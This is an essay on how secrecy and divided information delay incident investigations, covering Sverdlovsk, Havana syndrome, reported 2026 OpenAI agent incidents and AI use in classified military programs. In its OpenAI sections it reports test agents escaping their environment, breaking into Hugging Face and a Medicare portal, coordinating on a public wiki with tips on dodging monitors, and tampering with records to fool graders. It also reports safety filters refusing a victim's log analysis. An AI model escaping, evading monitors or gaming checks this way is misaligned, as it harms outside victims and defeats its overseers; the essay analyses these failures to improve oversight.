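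The bias also appears outside the student laboratory. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on decision-making in children's heart medicine, cites work in which clinical teams were significantly more likely to misdiagnose a case when the facts were divided among them. Incentives do not seem to cure the bias. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that paid its groups and gave them the same goals, and they still chose the worse option most of the time. Secret projects add a difficulty that the laboratory lacked, because every student was free to mention everything. Two investigators from different compartments may have to ask permission first, and they have no way of knowing which permissions to ask for.

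Investigators could easily copy some of what helped groups in the laboratory. Earlier research reviewed by Nicholson and colleagues found that groups did better when members could see who knew what. This is a problem for compartmented projects, which often hide that information. In another experiment, 40 percent of groups found the best answer when members exchanged facts before saying which option they favored, compared with 7 percent when they began with their preferences. An investigation could follow the same order without weakening secrecy by collecting each team's facts before anyone offers a theory.

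AI agents have a similar weakness, which matters if a company uses them to investigate its incidents. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) opens with the example of three agents diagnosing a system failure, one with network logs, one with hardware sensor data and one with software errors. The researchers then tested groups of agents on 65 hidden-profile tasks, using 15 models. With the facts divided among their members, the groups got 30.1 percent right, while single agents with all the facts got 80.7 percent. The agents could use a hidden fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they seldom asked what the others knew, and larger groups did worse. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which are well behind current ones, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how today's agents would perform.

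A better procedure recovers much of the loss. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) added a controller that tracks how the agents' opinions shift and chooses what kind of message comes next. When the group grows confident without new evidence, the controller can have the agent who disagrees most challenge the leading answer. When the discussion becomes repetitive, it can ask the agent who has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned. It never answers the question itself. This improved accuracy across 12 models, and some groups beat agents that had all the evidence from the start. A human chair could do the same, but only if the participants are allowed to answer.

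### Sverdlovsk, 1979

A cover story works much like the common facts in a hidden-profile task, because everyone has heard it and it suggests the wrong conclusion. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat or handled sick animals. American agencies suspected spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

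Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, pressed the Soviet government for years to let independent scientists investigate the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had worked on the outbreak came to the United States and presented the official account of 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Meselson and three of his later co-authors attended. They found the account plausible but short of evidence, as they acknowledged in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). They were capable specialists and could question the speakers, but they had only the facts that the Soviet side had brought.

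The account was persuasive partly because some of it was true. Livestock south of the city had died of anthrax that April. The disease had been present in the region since before 1917, so an outbreak among sheep was not unusual.

The team finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The team therefore worked from what was left:

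- a government list of 68 dead, which officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families
- interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead, mainly about where each victim had been in the days before falling ill
- names and dates on gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- weather records from the city's airport, which the team got from an archive in Colorado

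Meselson and colleagues were able to establish where 66 patients lived and worked, and they mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven were in a strip about four kilometers long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip. The six villages with sick animals lay farther out along the same line, one of them 50 kilometers away.

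The team dated the release using five victims who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday, April 2, and the first recorded patient fell ill on April 4. Between those dates, the wind blew along the line of cases only on April 2, and it seldom did so again that month. This and the autopsy evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores led the team to conclude that an airborne release from the laboratory had caused the outbreak. The release also explained the anthrax cases among sheep.

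The false cause and the confiscated records show that this was mostly concealment. A need-to-know rule might at most explain why the military did not inform even the local health authorities, although Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that doctors who understood the outbreak might have saved more lives. Giving more people access would not have helped, because the people who controlled access did not want a correct diagnosis.

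The investigation succeeded by using facts that nobody had thought to conceal or could have concealed, but it came 13 years late and was incomplete. The team did no interviews in the military compound that housed the laboratory, and the laboratory's officials said they knew of no escape. Meselson and colleagues established where and when the spores got out, but not what had gone wrong inside the laboratory. Outsiders who trace an AI incident from the victims' computers may likewise be able to show which company's agent broke in and when, but not why.

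### Havana syndrome

Investigators sometimes get into the compartments and still can't settle the question. From late 2016, American diplomats and intelligence officers in Havana, and later in other countries, reported sudden noises or pressure in the head followed by dizziness, pain and trouble concentrating. The State Department asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to assess possible causes. In its 2020 report, the Academies' committee judged that directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy was the most plausible of the mechanisms it considered, at least for the cases with the most distinctive early symptoms. The committee complained that it lacked much of the detail, some of which was classified and some withheld for other reasons, such as medical privacy.

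American intelligence agencies then set up a panel of cleared experts from inside and outside the government, who could read classified files and question intelligence officials. In a summary released in February 2022, the panel reached a conclusion close to that of the earlier report. It found that pulsed electromagnetic energy could plausibly explain a core group of cases, but that the evidence had important gaps. The agreement counts for less because David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had a leading role in both panels. But if the classified files had contained a decisive fact about the mechanism, the second panel should have been much more certain than the first.

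Access also did not produce agreement about who, if anyone, was responsible, a question outside the second panel's remit. The seven agencies that examined the matter all had far better access than the National Academies. In March 2023 most of them judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary had caused the illnesses. In January 2025 two moved to roughly even odds that a foreign actor had at least developed a device that could do such harm, while the other five did not change their judgments.

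Access did let the cleared panel rule out the simplest suspicion about the 2020 report, that its authors would have reached a very different view of the mechanism if they had seen the secret files. But the facts most likely to settle the matter were probably not in any file. Nobody had instruments running beside the victims when the symptoms began, and doctors examined many of them only long afterwards, with no test that could identify the injury. The panel therefore recommended work on detectors and on medical tests that could pick up signs of harm soon after an event.

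## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents: who knew what, and when

The Havana investigators were missing evidence because nobody had collected it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was plenty of evidence, but Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of it. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an intruder it could not identify. OpenAI had the intruder's transcripts but did not know there had been an intrusion.

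OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Two models took part, but an internal model that only a few OpenAI staff used did most of the hacking.

### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week, removed the intruder, replaced the affected credentials (passwords and access keys) and told law enforcement. The activity looked like the work of an autonomous AI system, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. The company suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open model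 with no restrictions, but not a test inside an AI company.

When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack log, their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running it on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

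OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had touched any OpenAI data. The rest of the sequence comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | Unaware of any threat | Running the tests, unaware that agents have reached the internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into its production systems | Unaware |
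| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | Has no idea that it is involved |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | Still does not know the source | An alert reveals agents attacking its own research network, and it starts stopping the tests |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in its agents' files and makes the connection |
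| 21 | Named as the victim in OpenAI's statement | Admits publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on July 20 almost by accident. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

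In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true but incomplete. OpenAI gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference in August, and the programmer Simon Willison used it to compile a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company learned of its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day later, while cleaning up something else.

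Each company still needed the other's information for a full account. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on July 27 but could describe one important piece of software only in general terms. OpenAI named it the next day. Hugging Face, in turn, could show that most of the agents' actions had failed and that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

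### Which delays secrecy could explain

Other agents had reached the internet as early as May. The agents behind the break-in did so on July 8, and OpenAI identified itself as the source twelve days later, on July 20.

The first five, up to the end of the intrusion on July 13, had nothing to do with secrecy, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed what was happening. The company had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had mainly applied this to coding agents and not to research tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since the system was improved with knowledge of this incident. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also reads OpenAI's report as proof that the earlier monitoring was inadequate.

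For up to three more days, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but did not announce it. The silence may have done some harm, since OpenAI could not respond to a breach it had not heard of. But it was reasonable, because Hugging Face was still removing the intruder and had no suspect to ask privately. After the announcement, OpenAI took a day to make contact.

That leaves July 17 to July 20, when the companies were in touch and together had most of the answer. If they had compared short lists of server names, account names and stolen credentials on the first day, they might have found the match then, although OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name. Neither company seems to have refused such a comparison. OpenAI thought it was only a customer, so it asked what a customer would ask, and Hugging Face had no reason to give sensitive evidence to one of its many customers.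 As with the pictures of Columbia, nobody could show beforehand that the comparison was needed.

By then the delay could no longer hurt Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion on its own, but OpenAI's tests were still running. On July 19 agents took over more of the company's research network and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, about three hours before responders began stopping the runs. If the companies had found the match on July 17 and OpenAI had stopped the tests at once, this probably would not have happened.

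OpenAI's announcement quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as arguing that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He has an interest in making this argument because his business is built on open models. Secrecy between the companies can account for at most six of the twelve days, and probably fewer. This division of the days relies on OpenAI's account of what it knew, because the outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's own investigation.

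### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

OpenAI concedes that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. In late May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

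On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal server, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and set up a replacement with tighter rules. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. The agents were back on the internet on July 8 and soon had a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board on July 5 and did not see why the agents' communication mattered. Incident responders had found the board on the day of the June 27 alert, which suggests that nobody passed the information on, rather than that an access rule blocked it. It would be strange for a need-to-know rule to stop incident responders from telling the leaders of incident response, and OpenAI does not mention such a rule.

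Secrecy may still have affected the response by keeping the July 5 responders from knowing how the internal-only model was trained. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and few people used it. If the responders did not know about this training, they had less reason to expect the agents to rebuild what they had lost. OpenAI has not said whether the responders knew.

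The way OpenAI sorted incidents probably did more harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, describes one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. On July 5, a single problem involved both a hijacked server, which looks like a matter for the security plan, and agents passing each other notes, which looks like a research finding. OpenAI acknowledged in August that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories. It is adding a procedure for agents that act against their operators' intentions. The procedure will specify which teams must take part and who may halt a test.

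OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 run should have stopped under that rule, since the responders already knew that the activity was real.

By July 23, staff had reported that every run involving that family of internal models had been shut down. But on July 29 they found another version still in light use. A company that keeps many unreleased models needs at least one person, like the coordinator at Conjecture, who has a complete list of them.

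### The German wiki

People with no access to OpenAI reconstructed its next public incident. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective searched the public internet for traces of AI agents. They found more than 15,000 agent edits on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

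Like any wiki, DseWiki keeps a dated history of its edits, from which the researchers built a timeline. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarizes it:

- On May 24 agents began posting lists of links.
- On June 2 a human moderator noticed and started to clean up.
- From June 16 the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning in ZZZ.
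- On June 22 the activity fell to zero, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

The wiki researchers could learn more about motive than the outsiders at Sverdlovsk had, because the edits were the agents' own messages. The agents had a time limit on their tasks and were leaving each other answers, along with tips on avoiding restrictions and human monitors. The edit history could not show how they had chosen this wiki or when OpenAI found out. If these agents had written only to servers inside OpenAI, as the agents in May did, outsiders would have had nothing to find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that volunteers soon found more sites.

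OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the findings on September 4, and did not say when it had learned of it. The edits had stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that employees had seen the activity and shut it down. If they are right, and the visits came shortly before the June 22 stop, somebody at the company knew about two weeks before the July 5 response that agents were using a public website as a message board. Reuters' unnamed sources gave a later date, saying that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts can be true, because an engineer who stops misbehaving agents in June may not tell an executive until August, if at all.

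Four people also told Reuters that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but that denial does not address whether officials knew and said nothing. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not immediately answer when asked what it had known and why it had waited.

Need-to-know secrecy is a poor explanation for this silence. The agents' messages were already on the open internet, so the only secret left was whose agents had written them, and the account names partly revealed that. The obvious benefit of silence was avoiding more bad publicity during the Hugging Face affair, and if that was the reason, it was concealment. OpenAI's defense is that it regarded the episode as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, and that the industry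 has no standard for reporting such cases. This defense has some merit, since nobody broke into anything comparable to Hugging Face's production systems. But the moderator who was deleting pages in June would have welcomed an explanation, and it would have revealed nothing about how the models work.

### The Medicare portal

Also in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

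After July, OpenAI went back through millions of records of past training and test runs, and it may have found the breach only then, so the delay alone does not show that it withheld the news. In that case, weak monitoring caused most of the three-month delay. If staff knew in June, the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notify the government. Either way, the people responsible for the portal got no warning over the summer that would have let them check their own logs while they still had them. OpenAI did notify Hugging Face, which had detected its intruder, on the day OpenAI made the connection.

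### Who had to be told

OpenAI had very little legal duty to tell anyone. Nolan found no American statute that required it to disclose such incidents, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told her that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover them. If an escape hurts nobody, for example, California's law covers it only if the model dangerously deceived its developer. OpenAI found agents trying to tamper with their records, but mostly to fool the automatic graders rather than the human staff. A prosecutor might argue that the law still applies, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach.

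Representative Pat Ryan said that after the July breach he and Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. Their letter did not have the legal force of a subpoena.

European rules go further. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets reporting deadlines that run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nolan mentions 15 days, and two days for the most severe cases. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different levels of the same scale. If the Hugging Face intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI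 became aware of it on July 20, the deadline would have been July 25.

The wiki does not clearly fit any of these categories, as The Next Web points out, so the gap that OpenAI complained of exists in the European code too. OpenAI reported it anyway. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report but would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed before or after the story broke. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, so a company can meet all its European duties without telling the owner of an affected website.

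### Voluntary disclosure

On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and publishing cases in which its models misbehave. With it came six reports from the previous six months. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says these were the first under the scheme, and that in one an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. That process may matter more than the publications, since the warnings of May and June had failed to reach the right people within the company.

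The scheme addresses one complaint about OpenAI's earlier practice. The Next Web had argued that the company published general categories of risk, such as a model sometimes evading oversight, but withheld actual instances. Instances are more useful to other developers, who can search their own records for the same behavior.

OpenAI still controls what outsiders learn under its disclosure scheme. The company wrote the criteria, and no regulator can penalize it for leaving a case out. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Readers therefore learned of a typical case at least two and a half months after it happened. Some of that delay presumably came from searching the records for old cases. Incidents that the new monitoring catches on the day they happen will be a fairer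 test of the scheme.

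## AI models inside classified government programs

OpenAI could search its past runs and publish 19 cases because it had its agents' transcripts. When a government agency runs a commercial model on a classified network, the company that trained it may have no transcripts to search. The agency, in turn, may not understand the model well enough to tell a harmless oddity from a dangerous fault.

### What each side holds

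Often a third company is involved. Claude, Anthropic's model, reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2026) reported that these two ran the secure software and cloud services that host it. An investigator would therefore usually have to collect the facts from three organizations:

| Organization | What it usually has | What it may lack |
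|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training history, test results, complaints from other customers | Prompts, answers, the outcome |
| Platform company | The software around the model, its data connections, perhaps activity logs | Training history, the reasons for a decision |
| Agency | Prompts, answers, intelligence files, the decision and its outcome | Training history, faults that appeared elsewhere |

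Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize the file on a building, and the summary leaves out a note that the building is now a clinic. The agency can see that the note is missing, but it can't easily tell whether the model tends to overlook notes deep in a long file or the platform's software cut the file short before the model received it. The developer could test the model for this fault if it had the prompt, but the prompt is classified. The agency also can't know whether the model makes the same mistake for hospitals and banks, and the developer can't warn those customers of a fault it doesn't know about.

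Responsibility for containment is also divided. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company was contesting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and Newsday (2026) described the filing as an attempt to debunk that label, so Anthropic had good reason to stress how little control it has. If its statement is accurate, someone at the agency or the platform company has to know how to stop a misbehaving model, because the developer cannot.

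*A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post based partly on private sources, gives a different account. In it, Anthropic had engineers on the deployment who could monitor queries, and automated filters that could flag a request for later analysis. The two accounts may be compatible. A cleared engineer might read a query at a military site but not be free to mention it at the company's offices, so a few employees could know a good deal while the people who train the model know almost nothing. Anthropic's access may also have shrunk after the dispute began.

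### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The apparent target was a neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, Maven gathers intelligence onto one map, and at Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. Analysts can also ask questions about the data in ordinary language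 through another layer of Palantir's software, which had used Claude as its language model. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times as many as had been possible before.

"AI" in Maven therefore means at least two things, and evidence that Maven played a part in a strike is not evidence that Claude did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for target identification, among other tasks. This gives Claude a role in the campaign, but nobody has shown publicly that it was used to choose this site.

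The error seems to have started years earlier. The official inquiry is unpublished, so the details come from journalists who spoke to unnamed officials. Bloomberg's September investigation is the fullest account, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes it. American databases listed the whole compound as military. By 2017 new walls apparently separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite picture showed a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

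Someone had the information that might have saved the school, but it never reached the people who chose the target. None of these accounts mentions an access rule that blocked it. Until the inquiry shows otherwise, this looks like bad data management rather than need-to-know secrecy.

Accounts of AI's role differ. Officials told the New York Times early on that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, according to Gizmodo. Military Times reported that former military officials also blamed people, who had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. But Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI as a contributing failure, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. According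 to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People may have supplied the wrong data, and their colleagues may then have trusted the software to catch the error. Erfan's headline gives AI a larger role than the article does, which treats AI as one failure among several. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, marks the involvement of Maven and Claude as "alleged", which seems right for now.

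Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which some users thought the software already did. The addition doesn't prove that the old version malfunctioned, but the company was evidently able to build such a check.

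In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. "We don't know exactly how these models were used", he told Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had kept to the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He may have been relying on how Maven normally works. But a human can make the final decision based on a bad summary, so his answer does not rule out a fault in Claude.

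Claude may have had nothing to do with this target, or it may have accurately passed on an outdated entry. It may also have had the contrary evidence and left it out, in which case Anthropic would need to fix a fault that could affect every customer. The prompts and answers for this target would probably show which happened, but if they still exist, they are on classified systems.

The Pentagon has been slow to publish what it knows about the strike on a school in Iran. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. According to Egypt Independent, Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, and an official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school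 strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers were demanding the findings by July. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not published it on October 23, according to EconoTimes.

A complicated history and the need to protect intelligence sources could justify some of this delay, but they are weaker reasons for not publishing even a short statement on whether a language model contributed.

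### What the contracts provide

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million. The contracts allow the Defense Department to brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faces. The companies agreed to brief the department on their models' performance, forecast risks, and take part in tabletop exercises (rehearsals of invented crises). Such exercises could reveal, before an accident, which facts each side lacks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when reporting on the risks of their own products.

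These contracts covered prototypes. OpenAI's amended contract of February 27, 2026, which covers classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at its combatant commands. The government completely redacted the contract's "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments, which may contain one.

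The next day OpenAI described the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. The company promised that cleared engineers would help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The model would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI says this lets it independently verify that the department respects its bans on mass domestic surveillance, on directing autonomous weapons and on automated high-stakes decisions.

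On paper this is much better for incident response than the arrangement Anthropic described in court, because people who understand the model would be close to the records. But the contract language that OpenAI quotes covers only what the department may do with the model. OpenAI describes the staffing and safeguards in its own words, and does not explain whether "in the loop" means reading transcripts every day or giving occasional advice. The published terms do not cover incidents, how long logs are kept, or whether a cleared researcher who finds a fault may describe it to the uncleared colleagues who would fix it. The redacted oversight section may cover some of this. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms, but it might then lose whatever access it has to the evidence.

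Public descriptions of such deals need careful reading. Shoker, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that companies deliberately keep their accounts of permitted military uses vague.

In a March update, OpenAI added that the department planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operations staff. Such a group could compare faults across models, although OpenAI described it as a forum on capabilities, privacy and national security and did not mention incidents. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, some not yet final. The need for such a group is growing because, after an incident in a system that uses several models, each competing developer could have only part of the explanation.

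### Secret tests before release

Government testers could tell both developers and agencies what to expect from a model. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, and officials discussed the resulting framework with leading companies in early August. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The benchmark that measures a model's skill is classified, and the administration does not plan to publish the framework.

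Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. During the review, the models would reportedly be kept in high-security environments, and even the developer's own employees would have limited access. The split between developer and classified user could therefore begin before release.

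Such tests can cause incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests in July, Nolan reports. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. If a classified American test went wrong in the same way, no publicly known part of the framework would require anyone to tell the people who received the emails.

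There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Campus Technology points out that detailed tests of attack skills could serve as a roadmap for attackers, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Semafor argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which helps with both attack and defense. It also suggests that there is little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe.

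Most of the critics want to see the rules rather than the test questions. In August five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. They wanted to know who decides that a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can appeal. Publishing this information would help attackers very little. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework and received 132 pages with nearly everything redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group's lead counsel on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that secrecy invites corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

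The civilian testing center has become less open too. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year. It has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the connection could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so it is unclear whether classification, politics or a staff shortage led it to stop publishing.

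### Exemptions and the channels that remain

Laws on AI incidents mostly do not cover classified government use. California's law excludes lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A developer with civilian customers still has duties for its general-purpose models. But if a fault appears only on a classified network and nobody tells the developer, the reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice never start.

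That leaves the agency's own investigation, whatever its contract with the developer provides, and pressure from Congress, the courts and the press. The investigation after Minab produced a report that the public has not seen, and most of what is known came from anonymous officials. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the findings. Even if he releases them and they describe a fault in Claude, no publicly known rule requires the Pentagon to give Anthropic the prompts and answers it would need to find the cause.

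## What compartments protect, and the added risk of each outsider

The Pentagon could give a serious reason for refusing to show Anthropic the prompts from Minab. The questions analysts ask about a target reveal what American intelligence knows, and each new reader might pass that on. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, organized the work of tens of thousands of people to limit this risk, and anyone who wants to admit outsiders to a secret AI project has to address it.

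### Groves's argument

The Army wanted to keep Germany from learning that the Allies were building a bomb, because the Germans might have sped up their own work or tried spying and sabotage. But the project had to hire thousands of people quickly, and however well it vetted them, some would probably be spies. Compartments limit what those spies can take. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* quotes Groves's view that compartments were "the very heart of security". He also thought they made people more efficient, because everyone stuck to their own job.

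The Army applied the idea to almost everything. It divided blueprints so that nobody could learn much about a plant from one set, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and told plant managers to split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Rank did not entitle anyone to information, and most members of Congress voted money for the project without knowing what it was.

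Groves's rule was that people should know everything they needed for their jobs and nothing else. A defender of Groves can fairly say that the Army broke the first part of this rule at Oak Ridge, where staff handled uranium without knowing how it could kill them.

Groves also made exceptions when the work required them. Security officers distrusted Oppenheimer because of his past Communist associations, but in July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Groves let Chicago and Los Alamos exchange information under an agreement that specified who could take part and what they could discuss. Project leaders could ask him or the district engineer for permission to discuss anything else. An incident investigator could work under a similar agreement, provided somebody answered such requests quickly.

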